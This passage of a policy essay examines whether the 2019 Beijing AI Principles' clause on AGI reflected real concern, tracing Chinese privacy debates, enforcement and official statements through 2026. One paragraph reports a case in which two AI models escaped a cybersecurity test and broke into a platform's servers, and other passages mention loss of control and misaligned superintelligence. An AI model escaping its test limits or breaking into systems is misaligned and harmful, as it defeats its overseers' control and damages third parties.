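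Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also answers the charge of positioning. It argues that even if Chinese scientists' warnings were a badly run influence operation, their main effect has been on public opinion inside China. This is a good point about statements made to Chinese audiences, but it works less well for the Beijing principles, which were launched with an official English version and a call for international dialogue.

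### Privacy from companies and privacy from the state

Hopeful and suspicious readers disagree partly over what "privacy" means. Ding said in the 2019 interview that privacy in China is often an instrumental right, which protects people from losing money when financial data leaks or from companies that misuse consumer data. Elsewhere, he said, people more often treat it as an intrinsic civil right that also protects them from government surveillance. He thought Chinese conversations about privacy dealt less with protection from the government. A Chinese company and a European regulator could therefore both endorse the Beijing principles' sentence on privacy while disagreeing about whether it applies to the police.

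Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, found much the same division in Chinese rules. They saw some similarity between China's AI principles and those of Europe and North America, but expected the outcome to differ significantly because the institutions and culture differ. Their main example was a 2018 national standard on personal information. It was strict on paper, and defined sensitive data more broadly than the European Union's data protection law does. Although it was formally voluntary, Baidu and the payment service Alipay both had to overhaul their data policies for failing to comply with its spirit. The standard offered little protection against the government. It had exemptions for security, health and "significant public interests", and Chinese courts, which answer to the legislature and in practice to the party, could not hold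 officials to a narrow reading of them. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that European law also has a vague public-interest exemption, but European courts can review how governments use it.

The same study describes a case that bears on the Beijing principle of informed consent. WeDoctor, a Tencent-backed health company, worked with local governments to offer rural residents free check-ups, including blood tests and electrocardiograms. The results went automatically into the company's cloud under a personal identification number, without the patients' consent, and WeDoctor used them to train its diagnostic AI. Roberts and colleagues explained that some people in China might accept this because rural areas have few doctors and the shared data could help many patients at little risk to each. They still judged it unethical to override individual rights so easily.

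Many Chinese people care about privacy. When Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2018 that they were often willing to trade it for convenience, he met a fierce backlash online. In one survey that Roberts and colleagues cite, 54% of respondents called personal data breaches "severe". MERICS reports a 2019 survey in which more than 70% worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. It also describes a man who sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its face scanners and won. These cases fit Ding's distinction, since the public made progress against companies. Ding later softened the distinction a little, telling KAS that people in China could discuss even government surveillance in some contexts.

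The Carnegie Endowment (2023) took a similar view of a later Chinese draft regulation on AI, writing that there was "little real international disagreement" over its high-level principles and that the details were the difficult part.

### Principles without teeth

Ding thought that statements like the 2019 principles "don't have teeth" unless somebody enforces them or puts resources behind them. By resources he meant funding for research on the issues, technical meetings between researchers, and unofficial or semi-official diplomacy. He applied the same test to American companies, saying that Google, Microsoft and Amazon publish ethical positions on subjects such as facial recognition but that "behind the scenes they'll chase profit motives". He expected the same of Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. He did not mean to dismiss the principles, and he pointed out that the United States and China had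 cooperated on climate research and nuclear safety under similarly broad language.

Ding also objected to examining China in isolation. American companies and security agencies violate privacy extensively too, and he quoted a Yale legal scholar's remark that outsiders often "project our worst fears" about technology onto China. MERICS accepted that every country has a gap between ethical principles and practice, but found China's "particularly pronounced" because the party relies on AI to govern. MERICS's argument is stronger on state surveillance, for the reason Roberts and colleagues give about the courts, but Ding's comparison seems fair for companies' promises.

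Ding once called one of BAAI's contributions "PR-based", but he was writing about its technical research, so the remark is no evidence that he considered the Beijing AI Principles a publicity exercise. It appeared in *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), the 73rd issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. BAAI's dean had presented a large set of labeled images as the institute's achievement, but the paper behind it came from Megvii and only acknowledged support from BAAI and two established funding programs. Ding asked what BAAI had added, and why companies would set up joint laboratories with it when they could work with a university. He explicitly exempted BAAI's work on ethics and safety from the criticism and referred readers to earlier coverage of that work. ChinAI's 52nd issue had dealt with the principles.

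Since 2019, China has added a good deal of enforcement outside the Beijing AI Principles. By 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the internet regulator was writing rules for online algorithms, a government-affiliated research academy was developing tests for "trustworthy AI", and the science ministry was promoting ethics review boards. A draft regulation, translated by the American research center CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires organizations that develop AI to set up ethics review committees or hire outside ones. China released a final trial version in April 2026. Clark was right to expect regulation, but these measures don't show that the Principles shaped it. Stricter enforcement also wouldn't satisfy every critic, because by CSET's description the committees must confirm that a technology neither endangers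 human lives nor undermines the "Communist Party-led social order".

### What the early coverage left out

Foreign commentators in 2019 paid far more attention to surveillance than to AGI. The table covers nine early pieces, including the Chinese launch report. Tai and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, simply listed the principles alongside two other Chinese documents.

| Source | Date in 2019 | Surveillance or social credit | The clause on AGI |
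|---|---|---|---|
| China Daily | 26 May | No | No |
| MIT Technology Review's opening, in EISMD | 31 May | Yes | No |
| Clark | 3 June | No | Quoted |
| Packt Hub | Early June | Yes | Summarized |
| CMS | 5 June | Yes | No |
| TechNode | 13 June | Yes, at length | One mention |
| Tai and Webster | 20 June | No | No |
| Hannover Messe | Undated | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute | 16 August | Yes | No |

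Six of the nine raise surveillance or social credit. Three mention the clause on AGI, but none examines its content or why it was included. One likely reason so few mention it is that the launch report, which gave many foreign readers their first account of the principles, describes the passages on privacy, risk and employment but omits long-term planning. Clark and Packt Hub, who mention the clause, both worked through the text of the principles.

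The Future of Life Institute interview is the most surprising case, because its series is about AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend. The host, Lucas Perry, asked Ding at some length about Chinese thinking on superintelligence. But when Perry listed the contents of the Beijing AI Principles, from privacy to avoiding a malicious race, he left out the only principle on superintelligence. Later scholars paid it only slightly more attention. Roberts and colleagues summarized the principle as "foresight" about future threats, and Gal, who thought the long-term outlook unique, described the principle as planning for AI's "expected development trajectory" without naming AGI or superintelligence.

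## Whether the clause on AGI expressed real concern

None of the early commentators explained why Zeng's group had put a clause on AGI into the Beijing AI Principles. Readers have to infer the motive from what the drafters wrote before and after 2019, what the government adopted, and what Chinese institutions did about the risk. This evidence may support different conclusions, because Zeng, BAAI and the science ministry could each have had their own reasons for wanting or allowing the clause.

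### What the drafters believed

Zeng's team had already recommended planning for AGI and superintelligence in its 2018 comparison of AI principles, a technical paper that few diplomats would have read. This is some evidence of real concern, but the comparison also showed Zeng which topics the most complete foreign lists covered. A drafter who only wanted a complete list would have added AGI whether or not he worried about it.

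The clause's odd wording counts against that explanation. Besides AGI and superintelligence, it names "Augmented Intelligence", a term that the Asilomar principles don't use. In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) use the term more radically than usual, for people who extend their minds with technologies such as brain-computer interfaces. They expect such people to share a future society with four other forms of "intelligent life": ordinary humans, digital humans, AGI and superintelligence. Zeng and Lu both worked on the Beijing principles. If they already had this meaning in mind in 2019, the clause's three subjects belong together, and it owes more to their research interests than to a foreign template. A text from four years later can't prove that they did, but the link is plausible because the Beijing principles already had a passage on "optimizing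 symbiosis".

The 2023 principles also suggest that Zeng's concern always differed somewhat from the one behind Asilomar. Zeng and colleagues expect AGI and superintelligence to be alive, and want designers to give them consciousness, emotion, empathy and altruism. They hope superintelligence will surpass people in altruism as well as intellect. Under the principles, these systems should obey human laws and must not harm people. In return, humans should not threaten the survival of AGI as a group for their own benefit, unless its existence poses an extreme risk to human existence. Zeng is also chief scientist of BrainCog, an open-source platform for building AGI, and was the first-listed author of a survey in China on whether people can and should develop strong AI. All this is good evidence that he thinks AGI is possible and important, but weaker evidence that he saw it mainly as a danger.

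Zeng's later warnings are blunter. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He has also warned the UN Security Council of that risk, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In a November 2025 lecture, he compared humanity's position before a superintelligence to that of ants before humans, and pointed out that few people have ever thought of protecting ants. Peking University's Yenching Academy summarized the lecture in *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*.

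Some of his evidence is poor. At the same lecture he described a military AI that tried to attack an officer who was trying to stop it, and called this "a true case". The story closely resembles one that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and then retracted, saying it was a thought experiment. Believing a doubtful story doesn't rule out being worried, and perhaps even suggests it.

Zeng has made the argument to Chinese readers too. *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between the two, appeared on 9 January in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily published an English version a month later as *Superintelligence development* (2026). In it Zeng says that small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. He expects the usual way of teaching AI human values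 through people's feedback to fail for such a system, and concludes that it is better "to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety. At a forum in Beijing in July, he said that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *The Risk of AI Replacing Humans and Causing Human Extinction Has Always Existed* (2026).

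Zeng would not have needed the *People's Daily* interview if he had been feigning concern only for a foreign audience. But his warnings have also helped his career. He sat on a UN advisory body on AI, contributed to the International AI Safety Report, and now directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, roughly a city-level counterpart to a national AI safety institute. Many researchers also became more worried after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so his later statements are better evidence of his views now than in 2019. The 2018 paper and the clause's unusual features are better evidence for 2019, and they suggest the concern was sincere.

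Other Chinese scholars had taken the subject seriously before the principles appeared. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay that treated superintelligence as an existential risk. Ding translated it for the 14th issue of his newsletter, long before the 52nd issue covered the Beijing principles. In the introduction to *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compares Zhao to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and lists three of Zhao's proposed safeguards. The first is to secure practically unlimited energy, so that people need not compete with a superintelligence for it. The second is to build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI if it tries to rewrite its own program. The third is a new world political order based on Zhao's idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, argued in a 2018 essay that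 researchers should not pursue strong AI even if it were possible.

Neither essay shows what Zeng's group thought, but both make it harder to argue that AGI risk was a foreign topic that a Chinese drafter would include only to please foreigners. It would also have been a strange topic to choose for that purpose. In May 2019 the OECD governments had just adopted principles that left AGI out, and most foreign commentators ignored the clause.

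### What the government took up

The government's own experts soon published nearly the same clause, but without its three nouns. On 17 June 2019, 23 days after the launch in Beijing, the science ministry's expert committee issued its eight Governance Principles, which DigiChina translated in *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019). Zeng was on the committee and contributed to the text. The last principle calls for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" and for ensuring that AI "always" develops in a direction that benefits society. The Beijing clause also calls for continuing research on potential risks and uses the word "always" for the goal. The committee's wording is a little stronger, because it calls for people to "ensure" the outcome, while the Beijing clause only calls for them to consider "strategic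 designs" for it.

Perhaps the committee thought AGI too speculative for an official document, or some members did not believe in it. It may also have chosen a phrase broad enough to include AGI without starting an argument about definitions. A simpler explanation, which has some support in the rest of the text, is that the committee softened the more pointed passages generally. The Beijing principles warn against a "malicious AI race" and urge caution about applications that could greatly affect employment. The Governance Principles contain neither warning, although they keep the less contentious Beijing language on platform monopolies and on withdrawing consent for the use of data. They also call for "full respect for each country's principles and practices", a diplomatic reservation that Zeng's group had not made.

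The omission therefore shows only that the national committee, with Zeng taking part, did not adopt AGI as a subject, not that officials dismissed the risk or that Zeng had been insincere in May. For that reason, the Beijing clause can't be cited as the Chinese government's position in 2019. Even the status of the June text is a little uncertain, because AGORA's database records the Chinese central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as enacted, but only the expert committee signed it.

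Official language on advanced AI became stronger over the next seven years and came from more senior people. In September 2021 the same committee issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls this the first hint that concern about the most advanced systems was entering policy, but points out that it was non-binding guidance from one ministry. In October 2023 Xi Jinping used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement on how countries should govern AI together. Weeks later, a vice minister attended the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and China signed a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm.

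Words like these are hard to interpret, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Party leaders had said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan judged from the context that they mainly meant national security and China's own control of the technology. When the internet regulator began requiring *anquan* evaluations of algorithms, it was mainly looking for politically sensitive content.

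The party's decision of July 2024 is less ambiguous. The leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a passage on public safety, shortly after food and drug safety and biosecurity. It dealt with AI-generated content in another section. Sheehan inferred that the leaders had in mind large-scale dangers comparable to disasters or epidemics, though it was still unclear which ones. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A later commentary in the *People's Daily* came closer to the concern about AGI, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on controlling general-purpose models. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for monitoring, early warning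 and emergency response.

Xi repeated that proposal at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Xinhua's commentary *Let AI Continually Improve the Well-Being of All Humanity* (2026), he also asked how people should live with machines that have begun to think. The commentary does not mention AGI or superintelligence by name, and most of it is about development and cooperation. It celebrates China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which exists mainly to help poorer countries build and use AI.

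A week later the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article on its website about an accident in the United States in which two OpenAI models escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, wrote that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real danger and not science fiction. The article rejected giving up AI development. Besides expressing concern, it made a political point by blaming the accident partly on America's market-led approach.

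In November, an article in *Qiushi* went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Beijing clause had only hinted at a similar fear. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of the Chinese debate, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in any outlet of such authority. However, some readers may take it for the journal's own view, and the article does not call for slowing down. Three days later Xi met Donald Trump, who afterwards said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail.

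Party publications and officials differ in how they talk about advanced AI. In June 2026 another party journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, carried an essay that called AI a tool without consciousness. Yang (2026), in *What We Need More of as AI Grows Stronger*, described the panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. According to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the party's hold on power. A leader can take that danger seriously without believing in superintelligence, so such warnings shouldn't count as support for the clause.

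### What Chinese institutions did

The research that the clause called for came slowly. Sheehan dates the first visible concern among China's leading scientists to about 2020. In a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who had once lectured the Politburo on AI, and his co-authors argued that if such a system improved itself until it far surpassed people, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Chinese work on the subject grew quickly only after ChatGPT's release, so the clause probably did little to cause it. Most of the research came from universities, with relatively little from the leading companies.

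BAAI did act on the subject it had named in 2019. In June 2023 it gave a full day of its annual conference to the safety of the most advanced AI, with Chinese and foreign scientists, and its dean was among the senior figures who spoke publicly about the risks that year. BAAI also collaborated with the organizers of the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of senior Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. The participants signed a joint statement on limits that AI developers should not cross. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and the head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. BAAI has also tested models for safety and worked with Singapore on adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

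In 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organizations on it. Singer and colleagues expect the listing to make contact with American researchers harder. The listing shows how the US government sees BAAI, but it isn't evidence either way about the academy's views on AGI.

There has been less action at the national level. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about it and concluded that its main function was to represent China abroad. Its website seemed to exist only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The association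 did not appear set up to test advanced models itself, and it had no visible staff or budget of its own. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees.

This fits the diplomatic reading well, but the association is a network, and some of its members test models, including BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Zeng's institute in Beijing also appears to evaluate Chinese models. Some of these tests check for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, and others check for content that the government considers harmful to China's image. Singer and colleagues found the quality of the work hard to judge. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed domestic safety commitments modeled on international ones. By Ding's test of money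 and enforcement, these efforts amount to some money and very little enforcement directed at AGI.

Chinese institutions are also still trying to build AGI, despite worry about it. In 2024, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments. According to jacquesthibs, it now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That would be a step toward the self-improvement that Gao's paper and *Qiushi* both warned about.

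The 2026 debate over slowing AI development further tested Chinese concern. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that Chinese officials were mostly objecting to what Amodei wrote about China, since the essay also called for tighter controls on chip exports to Chinese companies. They found that Chinese experts doubted his motives and whether a slowdown could work, but did not reject the idea outright. Some influential people told them privately that they were increasingly worried. Gao remained unpersuaded, telling a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier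 Research*).

Gao hasn't necessarily changed his mind since 2021. In 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, and someone who expects it to be both dangerous and far off can consistently support research on the danger while opposing limits today. The Beijing clause takes that position, since it encourages research and restricts nothing. Its drafters could believe all of it without giving anything up, so China's failure to slow down can't show that they were insincere.

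### Concern and diplomacy together

The people who approve a list of principles need not share a motive. According to Singer and colleagues, the safety association's leading experts appear to be genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, while the government probably supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. Something similar may well have happened in 2019, with Zeng writing the clause because he cared about its subject, and BAAI and its backers accepting it because it required nothing of them and made Beijing look farsighted. No public record of their deliberations confirms this, but it would explain both the unusual clause and its absence from the national text three weeks later.

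Diplomatic motives can also strengthen real concern. Sheehan noted that China had reasons to attend the Bletchley summit whether or not its leaders feared advanced AI, because they did not want other countries to write the rules without them. But the summit and the international statements around it gave Chinese scientists who did fear advanced AI standing at home. Singer and colleagues credit this recognition with making AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though still secondary to growth. Officials who wanted a say in international rules needed people who could talk credibly about catastrophic risk, and those people then had a better chance of being heard in Beijing.

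In a January 2026 interview, Zeng recommended that the whole world adopt Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. A few paragraphs later, he closed by warning that a rush for quick success might lead humanity into an irreversible situation.
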